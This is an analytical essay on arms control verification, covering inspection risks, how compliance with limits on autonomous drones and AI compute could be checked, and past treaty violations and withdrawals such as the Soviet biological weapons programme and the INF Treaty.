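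Governments have also demanded inspections they did not want. In Cold War negotiations, the United States sometimes proposed measures it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1984, the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded inspections of all military and government-owned facilities under a chemical weapons treaty. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept. A public call for strict inspections is therefore weak evidence that a government wants a treaty.

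Another rival explanation is that states use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds this motive in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Nixon administration wanted missile defences at twelve sites, but the Senate approved the first phase in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The Defense Department then began to favour strict limits on both sides, so that the Soviet Union could not build more than Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to spend more, the department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, but the treaty allowed each side two.

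Satellites could see missile defence sites, as they could missile silos, so a treaty without inspectors was possible, but the ability to monitor did not decide what the treaty said. A complete ban on missile defences would have been easier to verify because it would also have outlawed testing, but Pentagon officials preferred a greater risk of Soviet cheating to giving up their own tests.

Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an unequal treaty. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, in which Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and in return the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific.

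But such a bargain requires the two sides to agree roughly on who would win an arms race. In the model they do, because each state knows everything except whether the other is secretly arming. If both expect to win, neither sees a surplus to share, and even perfectly safe inspections would not produce a deal. This may be the case today. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* examines why the United States, Russia and China are more inclined to compete for military advantage than to pursue arms control.

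The trade-off between transparency and security therefore better explains which weapons states limit and how they check compliance than whether they want limits at all.

### Recent refusals

Russia and Iran have both recently refused inspections, saying that these would help their enemies attack them. New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. When it suspended the treaty in February 2023, it called American requests for inspections "openly cynical" because Ukraine had tried to strike the same sites with what Moscow said was American help. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports this complaint and several others, about visas, British and French nuclear weapons, and American aims in Ukraine.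 It also quotes the analyst Heather Williams, who thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine.

NTI's *Risky Business* notes that Russia did promise to keep to the treaty's limits on missiles and warheads. A state that feared espionage but did not want an arms race might make the same promise. Without inspections, however, the United States could not properly verify the warhead limit. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) reports that the last binding rules on transparency between the two arsenals ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

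Iran's fear of attack is easier to believe. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and its parliament then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran International reports that parliament accused the agency of passing on intelligence that had helped the attackers. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the IAEA called its lack of access a "proliferation concern", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that in August, Iran's atomic chief ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a procedure for wartime conditions was approved.

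Slavin's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* describes the 2025 suspension as both a defence against aggression and a calculated attempt to renegotiate the terms of inspection. A government hiding material for a bomb would also say it feared for its safety, so Iran's refusal alone cannot show whether it is hiding any. The United States faced the same question in Iraq and wrongly concluded that the government was hiding weapons.

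## What can be checked in an autonomous weapon

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether inspections reveal too little or too much depends partly on the technology, and its findings on drones are discouraging for arms control. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face a further difficulty, because inspectors might have to distinguish between two military uses of the same drone, one where a person approves each attack and one where nobody does.

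### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, how much military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its cost. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how the country could produce military drones in a war. An enemy could use that knowledge to choose targets for bombing or sabotage, and a competitor could copy the design of the power system.

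The two properties combine to give four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for a treaty. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, because inspections are risky but intelligence is often enough. Example: warships |
| **Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, because a treaty needs intrusive inspections but states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Example: drones since 2006 |

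To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 episodes. Sixteen involve widely used technologies whose military versions are easy to recognise, and only five fall in the dead zone.

Their account of long-range missiles gives another reason why the United States demanded inspections in 1964 but not in 1972. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart.

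### Drones and the dead zone

The five dead-zone episodes are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed to new limits only on biotechnology, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification system.

Anti-satellite weapons are the best-documented failure. The superpowers held three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk".

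Drones were easier to control when few outside the military had them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 export agreement, covered drones above certain range and payload limits. Vaynman and Volpe date the end of this period to 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. That year, federal agencies also converted the Predator, a military drone, to civilian use by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. By 2012, according to the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, the export rules covered only 7% of drone systems. Governments discussed further limits but agreed on none.

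The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the number of episodes suggests. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology high or low by weighing its attributes, without a formula, so other researchers could reach different ratings. They count motor vehicles as strong support for the theory because no treaty limits them, although the appendix mentions no attempt to negotiate one. They count early rifles, which no treaty limited, as neutral because states had little reason to limit them. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because its verification is so poor. A prediction is hard to refute if both a treaty and the lack of one can support it. The remaining cases are cyber weapons, drones and space technology, and the appendix's entry on drones cites no government that rejected a limit because inspections would be too dangerous.

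Vaynman and Volpe leave autonomy itself out of their 24 technologies because they exclude components and "enhancers" such as guidance packages. But they expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because any signs of military use would be in source code that governments would refuse to show. They therefore suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

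### What inspectors could learn from one drone

Suppose a treaty permits a small attack drone like the Kargu-2 only if a person approves every attack. Inspectors can look in several places for evidence that an army is following this rule.

An armed drone's exterior shows its size, its camera and perhaps its warhead. These details are hardly secret, since manufacturers display such drones at arms fairs. An antenna shows that the drone can receive orders, but not that it must wait for them. The clearest external evidence of autonomy would be a camera and a warhead with no radio or cable, because nobody could control the drone after launch.

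Inspectors at the factory could count the drones and examine their processors, but a supervised drone may carry the same processor as an autonomous one. The visit would also expose the factory's output, its suppliers and any shortages of parts.

Training data would reveal more, but would still be ambiguous. Thousands of labelled pictures of enemy tanks would show that engineers had trained the software to recognise tanks, but a supervised drone also needs that ability to suggest targets to its operator. An enemy could also use the pictures to work out which vehicles and kinds of camouflage the software had not been trained on.

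The most direct check would be to inspect the onboard software, which determines whether the drone waits for approval. But Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They also thought that governments would find such an inspection far too intrusive, and that an enemy who had read the code would know where to attack it. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even after a thorough inspection, an army could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

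Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to conceal on a large scale. If observers at an exercise saw fifty drones manoeuvring separately under five operators, they would have good reason to ask whether the drones were operating autonomously. They would also learn the army's tactics and how well its equipment worked. However, developers can do some of their testing in simulation, which outsiders cannot observe.

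Intercepted communications can show when a drone was in contact with its operator. If the drone hit a vehicle after ten minutes of radio silence, nobody approved the attack by radio at the last moment, but the operator may have picked the vehicle earlier. Reading the messages would settle more questions but would require access to codes and frequencies that an enemy could use for jamming.

Altmann suggests looking on the battlefield for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. The enemy can already see much of this, so collecting the evidence exposes few new secrets. But these signs help little with a single drone, because its final dive may look the same whether a person or the software chose the target.

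### Limits on hardware and procedures

Inspectors could avoid the software problem if a treaty banned all armed uncrewed vehicles. Altmann considers this the best option for verification, because bomb bays, guns and missile mounts are visible from outside. He also thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Inspecting the exterior works better for large aircraft than for cheap quadcopters, because soldiers can attach a grenade to a quadcopter in minutes.

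A less ambitious treaty could regulate how people operate the drones. Gubrud and Altmann propose that an operator take one unmistakable action to start the attack, and another to select the target whenever there could be any doubt which target is meant. The commander would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment.

Inspectors could check these procedures by examining consoles and manuals and watching crews train, without seeing the code that recognises targets. They would learn how the army intends to fight, but not what its drones could do if the procedures changed.

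### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check human control after an attack rather than search for autonomy beforehand. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. The system would work as follows:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that contains an identity code. The weapon does not work without the keys.
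2. The console records the video and data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack the target.
3. A computer calculates a hash of this recording. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, but from which nobody can reconstruct the recording.
4. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are public, stores the hash and the time of the command.
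5. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which makes its own record of when the weapon fired.
6. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.

If somebody later questions an attack, the state hands over the recording and the inspectors recalculate its hash. A match proves that nobody has altered the recording since the attack. The command must also have come before the shot, or it could not have caused it. Altmann would let the state delay the handover for months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that the recording no longer helps the state's enemy.

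Inspectors could also examine a random sample of recorded attacks. Suppose an army records 1,000 attacks and falsifies the recordings of 20 in which no person chose the target. If the inspectors examine 100 recordings and can recognise a false one, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if the army never recorded those 20 attacks, examining the recordings will not reveal them.

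Missing records are a more serious weakness than altered ones. The glass box on the weapon should reveal an unrecorded shot, but a drone like the Kargu-2 destroys itself when it attacks. Altmann suggests that such drones send their data to the control station just before impact. In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the link at that point. An honest army's records would then have gaps much like a cheat's, unless its drones used fibre-optic cables. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and develop rules for weapons that destroy themselves.

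Each side would also have to trust the glass boxes. Publishing a design does not prove that a particular chip follows it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a similar problem with security devices for AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. One of their solutions is to put two processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if the processors' results differ. The same idea might work for glass boxes. But no army would want a rival's component to be able to disable its weapons, so the box would probably have to report a mismatch and let the weapon keep working.

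### Verification through chips and data centres

Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements concern computing power rather than weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking how a state uses large numbers of AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Together they should reveal whether a state has described its known data centres honestly and whether it has hidden any others. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet.

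Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that requires no access to code. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer text queries, which require little data transfer, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. They think physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for technology that is not ready.

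These methods rely on the size of the activity, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Training a model to recognise vehicles from a drone can take far less computing. Suppose a large training run uses 2,000 chips for 90 days, or 4.32 million chip-hours, and the drone's model needs eight chips for a week, or 1,344 chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 99% of the large run's chip-hours, the remaining 1% would be enough to train 32 drone models.

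The army would not need a monitored data centre to train the model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they expect that a treaty could exempt consumer graphics chips. After training, the model would run on the drone's own processor.

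Monitoring data centres could still help check the larger systems that direct weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have built AI command systems that assign tasks to drones and formed partnerships with leading AI companies. If such systems depended on very large models, a treaty could restrict the use of weapons data in training them. Monitoring might also detect engineers using a large model to label training pictures for a small one, though they could use a freely downloadable model instead.

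Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control because inspectors have no reliable test for dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Inspectors could tell the Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable physical measurement exists for AI, and attempts to interpret the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

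One proposal is to monitor computing power only in military AI, on the hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to risk there than in AI generally. Its proponents say this still needs to be tested. The hypothesis seems doubtful for drones, which can be dangerous with very little computing power. Inspectors would also have to know which computers were doing military work, and Vaynman and Volpe expect that to be very hard.

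Altmann considers political will, more than technology, the main obstacle, because his glass boxes could use existing software and would add little to the cost of the weapons. They avoid the measurement problem that concerns Fujimoto and Benz, because they record what a person did instead of predicting what a neural network will do. But nobody has shown that they would work in a war against a state determined to cheat.

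### Possession, use and human control

A treaty could forbid states to possess autonomous weapons, forbid their use, or require a person to control every attack. Inspectors would need different evidence for each rule.

To check whether a state possesses autonomous weapons, inspectors can count its armed drones and the people trained to operate them. An army with far more drones than operators might be planning to let the drones choose targets, but it might be keeping most of them in reserve to replace losses. Inspectors cannot currently prove that the drones lack an autonomous mode. A ban on possession could therefore be enforced against large programmes with visible tests, but not against autonomous software on drones that the treaty permits.

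Evidence that weapons acted autonomously is easier to obtain when many of them act together. If a hundred drones attacked separate targets within seconds and the army had only ten operators in the area, it would be hard to explain the attack as human-controlled. For a single drone, investigators would need its data or a witness from the unit that launched it. Without either, whether it acted autonomously could remain unresolved, as it has in Libya.

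A sealed record could provide good evidence that a person gave the order to attack, but not that the person thought about it. Suppose an operator approves 60 targets in a minute. The record would show 60 commands, each given before its shot, and an average of one second per decision. Inspectors could call this a violation only if the treaty specified how much time or information an operator must have.

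Sealed records are also created only once fighting starts. An army could install autonomous software in peacetime and store it for years without creating a false record that anyone could find. The records could help establish responsibility after an attack, but they would do little to reassure a government that fears losing a war in its first few hours.

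## What suspected violations and absent rivals did to earlier treaties

A government can catch its rival cheating and still be unable to do much about it. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that monitoring deters a potential violator only if the violator expects a response that will leave it worse off. He had already studied the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that Iklé offered several answers to his question and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Opponents of arms control have since quoted the question as though it had no answer.

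### Why catching a cheat may change little

Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the balance from those that punish the violator. If the injured state builds only what it would have built without the treaty, the violator has lost nothing by trying. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, other states have to threaten something worse, such as a larger arms programme that could put the violator behind for years.

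Suppose that cheating is worth G to a violator who gets away with it, that monitoring detects it with probability q, and that other states then respond with probability r. A response takes away the gain and costs the violator a further L. Cheating does not pay if

qrL ≥ (1 − qr)G.

A purely restorative response has an L of zero, so it deters nobody unless detection and response are both certain. If the chance of detection, q, is 90% and the chance of a response, r, is 30%, L has to be at least 2.7 times G. Perfect monitoring would lower that minimum only to 2.3 times G, whereas doubling r to 60% would lower it to 0.85 times G.

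Iklé had reasons to expect a low r. Punishment requires a "double sacrifice" from the injured states, which must pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous competition. They may also care more about other business with the violator than about a violation that has already succeeded. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short".

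The evidence may also be too weak to persuade anyone who would rather not act. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but many friendly governments did not believe it. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 and could not persuade its critics that the factory had made weapons. Roberts thinks such episodes damaged American credibility, but also that some governments must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish anyone.

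States tend to leave enforcement to whoever feels most threatened. Roberts reports that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Even states that all want punishment may wait for one another. Suppose sanctions by a single state would be enough, and each state gains 2 if the violator is punished but loses 1 if it imposes the sanctions itself. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the states follow the same equilibrium strategy, the chance that none of them acts is 25% with two states and 46% with ten. In practice, sanctions usually need several countries, which is harder still to arrange.

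### Keeping quiet about a violation

A state with good intelligence services may know about a violation and say nothing. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, attribute this to the risk of exposing how the state found out. If the state publishes an intercepted phone call, the violator will change its phones. If the information came from a person, that person may go to prison or die.

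In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, report that American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop Pakistan, but withheld the information anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration did publish its photographs of Soviet missiles, to great diplomatic effect. A CIA memorandum complained the next year that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid". Carnegie and Carson suggest giving such evidence to an international organisation that can act on it and keep it secret.

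This dilemma would probably be acute for anyone accusing an army of using autonomous weapons. The best evidence that a drone chose its own target might be a recording of its radio link, or software that the accuser had stolen. Publishing either would show the accused army which weakness to repair.

News of a violation can also cause more violations. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, describes two ways this happens. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and will bring little disgrace, or they may feel directly threatened and arm in self-defence. A state that wants to preserve the rules should therefore publicise a violation when it can force the violator to stop, and hide it when it cannot and the news would lead others to violate the rules too. Carnegie and Carson find in declassified documents that American leaders treated foreign nuclear programmes in roughly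 this way. They warn that frequent concealment can eventually undermine confidence in enforcement.

By this reasoning, a lack of accusations is weak evidence that everyone is complying. An accusation may be a sign that the accuser expects to reverse the violation or no longer cares whether the treaty survives.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States soon destroyed its stockpile. Britain had already proposed a worldwide ban, which the Soviet Union at first opposed but accepted in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the superpowers removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership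 approved a massive expansion of its programme.

The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of its plants were ready to start making germ weapons if a major war with the United States seemed likely, and could have produced thousands of tons within a year.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were cheating too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the former scientists from the secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended compulsory KGB briefings claiming that the American programme continued. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

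American agencies had helped create this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

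Experts have not settled how much difference the deception made. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. Both could be right if the false reports made an illegal programme larger without causing it. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, and that the Central Committee documents obtained in 2006 never mention the deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, about fifteen years after the decision, so the omission proves little about whether the deception influenced it.

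Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told the people below them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to the United States, reached the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the most senior officials "must have known all along" and had used the fiction that the American programme continued to give their scientists a sense of urgency.

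People who wanted the programme for other reasons also found the American threat useful. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetics, and thought its leaders would pay for this only if it had a military purpose. According to one account, he said nobody would support ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who considered it ineffective. Another reason for the decision, according to Zilinskas, was that the programme could very probably be kept secret.

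There is good evidence that officials told Soviet scientists the United States was cheating, and that some scientists believed it. There is only weak evidence that the leaders who approved the programme believed it, and the military archives that might settle the matter are still closed.

Western governments got firm evidence of the Soviet violation in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it and agreed to open the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. As Iklé would have expected, the West had more urgent business with Moscow, including German reunification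 and nuclear arms reductions.

The Convention survived, and neither Britain nor the United States went back to making biological weapons. The US government had already decided that these weapons had little military use, so Soviet cheating gave it little reason to resume making them.

That restraint might not extend to autonomous weapons. An army whose drones wait for human approval may be unable to counter faster drones that don't, so it would have more reason to copy a rival that cheated. Verification is also lacking for autonomous weapons, and false accusations are just as hard to disprove. Soviet scientists kept hearing about an American programme even though the Soviet Union could not find one. It would be even easier to tell engineers that a rival's drones contained hidden software.

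### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to learn whether the other was developing new missiles that the treaty banned.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia had complained that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the 500 at which the ban began.

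Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the alleged deception in November 2018. The treaty allowed missiles not meant for use on land to be tested from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometres. Coats said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond that distance from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one, and that the tests together gave it a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States may have waited so long to give this account because Moscow could learn from it some of what American intelligence was able to track.

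In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés. The United States and its NATO allies stayed away, and the display could not have settled the dispute, because nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. Stronger evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral witness, but its claim matches what the United States and NATO had said years before.

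Russia made counter-charges. It said that the target missiles the United States used to test its missile defences were themselves banned weapons, and it also objected to American armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned those that delivered weapons, took off from the ground and had a range the treaty covered. Read literally, this could cover the Predator and Reaper drones. The United States replied that they were aircraft, which take off from a runway and return.

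The American reading was more sensible, because the negotiators of 1987 wanted to ban missiles, and armed drones like the Reaper did not yet exist. But the distinction works less well for drones that do not return. The one-way Shahed-type drones that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities since 2022 fly many hundreds of kilometres from ground launchers, and would have fitted the treaty's definition of a banned missile much better than the Reaper did.

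Russia's most substantial complaint was about American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, which used a launcher similar to one that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. American officials answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the same family in California. The Pentagon said this was not the system used in Europe. The test showed why Moscow would not accept a difference in software as reassurance, though it did not prove an earlier violation.

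The Russian violation was probably necessary for the American withdrawal, but not sufficient. The Obama administration had made the same accusation and stayed in the treaty. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he also pointed to China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned kind. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that cheating can be a sign that the balance of forces has moved against one party since it signed. Russia may also have felt that the balance had moved against it, since several nearby countries had acquired missiles that it could not legally build.

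After the treaty ended, the United States sent a land-based Tomahawk launcher to the Philippines, and Russia struck Ukraine with a new intermediate-range ballistic missile.

Negotiators on autonomous weapons face the same problem of definitions, because new machines will appear that no treaty text anticipated. The dispute over the launchers is the closest parallel, since a supervised drone and an autonomous one may also differ only in software. But the evidence would be worse, because a drone's flight path does not show whether a person or the software chose its target.

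### Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

The Ottawa Convention, better known as the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. Russia, the United States and China never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five border Russia. They gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

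None of them needed to accuse another member of cheating. Russia had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, but it was not bound by the treaty and so had not violated it. The ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. This was a reasonable belief after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although it does not follow that mines are the best protection.

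Russia's absence from the treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia was also outside it when Finland joined in 2012 and went on to destroy about a million mines. Finland thought then that it could do without mines, even though it did not trust Russia to give them up. The war changed Finland's estimate of how dangerous restraint might be. In stag hunt terms, S (the payoff from cooperating while the rival defects) fell, although Russia's behaviour towards the treaty had not changed.

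Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed, so geography did not force the decision. About 160 other states stayed as well. This fits Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism better than their pessimism mechanism, because the only countries that left were close to the danger. But pessimism might take longer to spread.

The treaty's withdrawal clause may have encouraged members to leave early. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave when it needed to, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. A neighbour that saw Ukraine's position had good reason to leave while it was still at peace.

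If willing states banned autonomous weapons without Russia, its neighbours would be in a similar position from the first day, but they might be able to wait longer before leaving, because a country with supervised drones might need only new software to make them autonomous. A country that has destroyed its mines has to manufacture new ones and train soldiers to lay them, and a Polish deputy defence minister said in December 2025 that Poland would start production again. Being able to convert drones quickly would help only if the treaty let a member withdraw quickly in wartime, and such a clause would also make the treaty easier to abandon.

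Russia might also react more strongly to a neighbour leaving a ban on autonomous weapons than to one leaving a ban on mines. Mines on the Finnish side of the border cannot attack Russia, but autonomous drones could.

### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023 to match the American position. All three countries were still observing moratoriums on nuclear explosions at the time.

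On 30 October 2025 Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In a television interview a few days later, he said Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin responded by asking officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

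In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling the shock wave to hide it. China denied this. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. It later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart, which were too weak for it to identify the cause. A well-hidden test might leave such a trace, but many harmless events would too.

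Washington had therefore announced its response more than three months before it publicly gave a date for any violation. One would expect this order of events if officials wanted to test anyway and needed a reason, but also if they had secret evidence and took time to decide how much to reveal. By the time DiNanno spoke, neither the United States nor Russia had announced an explosive test, and both presented their preparations as a reply to another country's.

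Part of the dispute is about what counts as a test. American officials hold that the ban covers every explosion with a nuclear chain reaction, however small, and suspect that Russia and China allow themselves tiny ones. Governments that promised to keep autonomous weapons under human control could similarly disagree about what counts as control. One army might consider it enough to approve a list of targets in the morning, while its rival considered that cheating.

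### Agreements that outlasted cheating

Violations do not always have such consequences. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that analysts often misunderstand their effects. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT II) by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data. The superpowers still concluded the INF Treaty in 1987, before resolving these disputes. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead other countries to adopt them, and North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT did not start a rush for nuclear weapons.

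Egel and Vaynman also say that the Soviet violations did not cause either agreement to collapse. This is right about the ABM Treaty, since the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and corrected it, but less convincing about SALT II. The United States never ratified SALT II but observed its limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them, citing Soviet violations as one reason.

Members may also have good reasons to keep an agreement that a rival is violating. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its parties to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but Egel and Vaynman consider the information from these flights critical to how it handled Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. The United States could show the photographs to allies without exposing its own intelligence sources, which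 eased the disclosure dilemma. It gave up this advantage when it left the treaty in 2020.

Compliance does not guarantee that a treaty will survive either. Perkovich points out that the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and later from the nuclear deal with Iran, although Russia and Iran were complying. It wanted missile defences that the ABM Treaty did not allow. A violation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to end an agreement. Much depends on whether the other parties still want the restraint and whether the violation puts them in danger.

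Egel and Vaynman chose their examples of surviving treaties to correct a pessimistic view, so those examples cannot show how often treaties survive. To find out, researchers would need to follow a full set of agreements, compare the violated ones with the rest, and allow for violations that governments concealed, which Carnegie and Carson's work suggests could be numerous.

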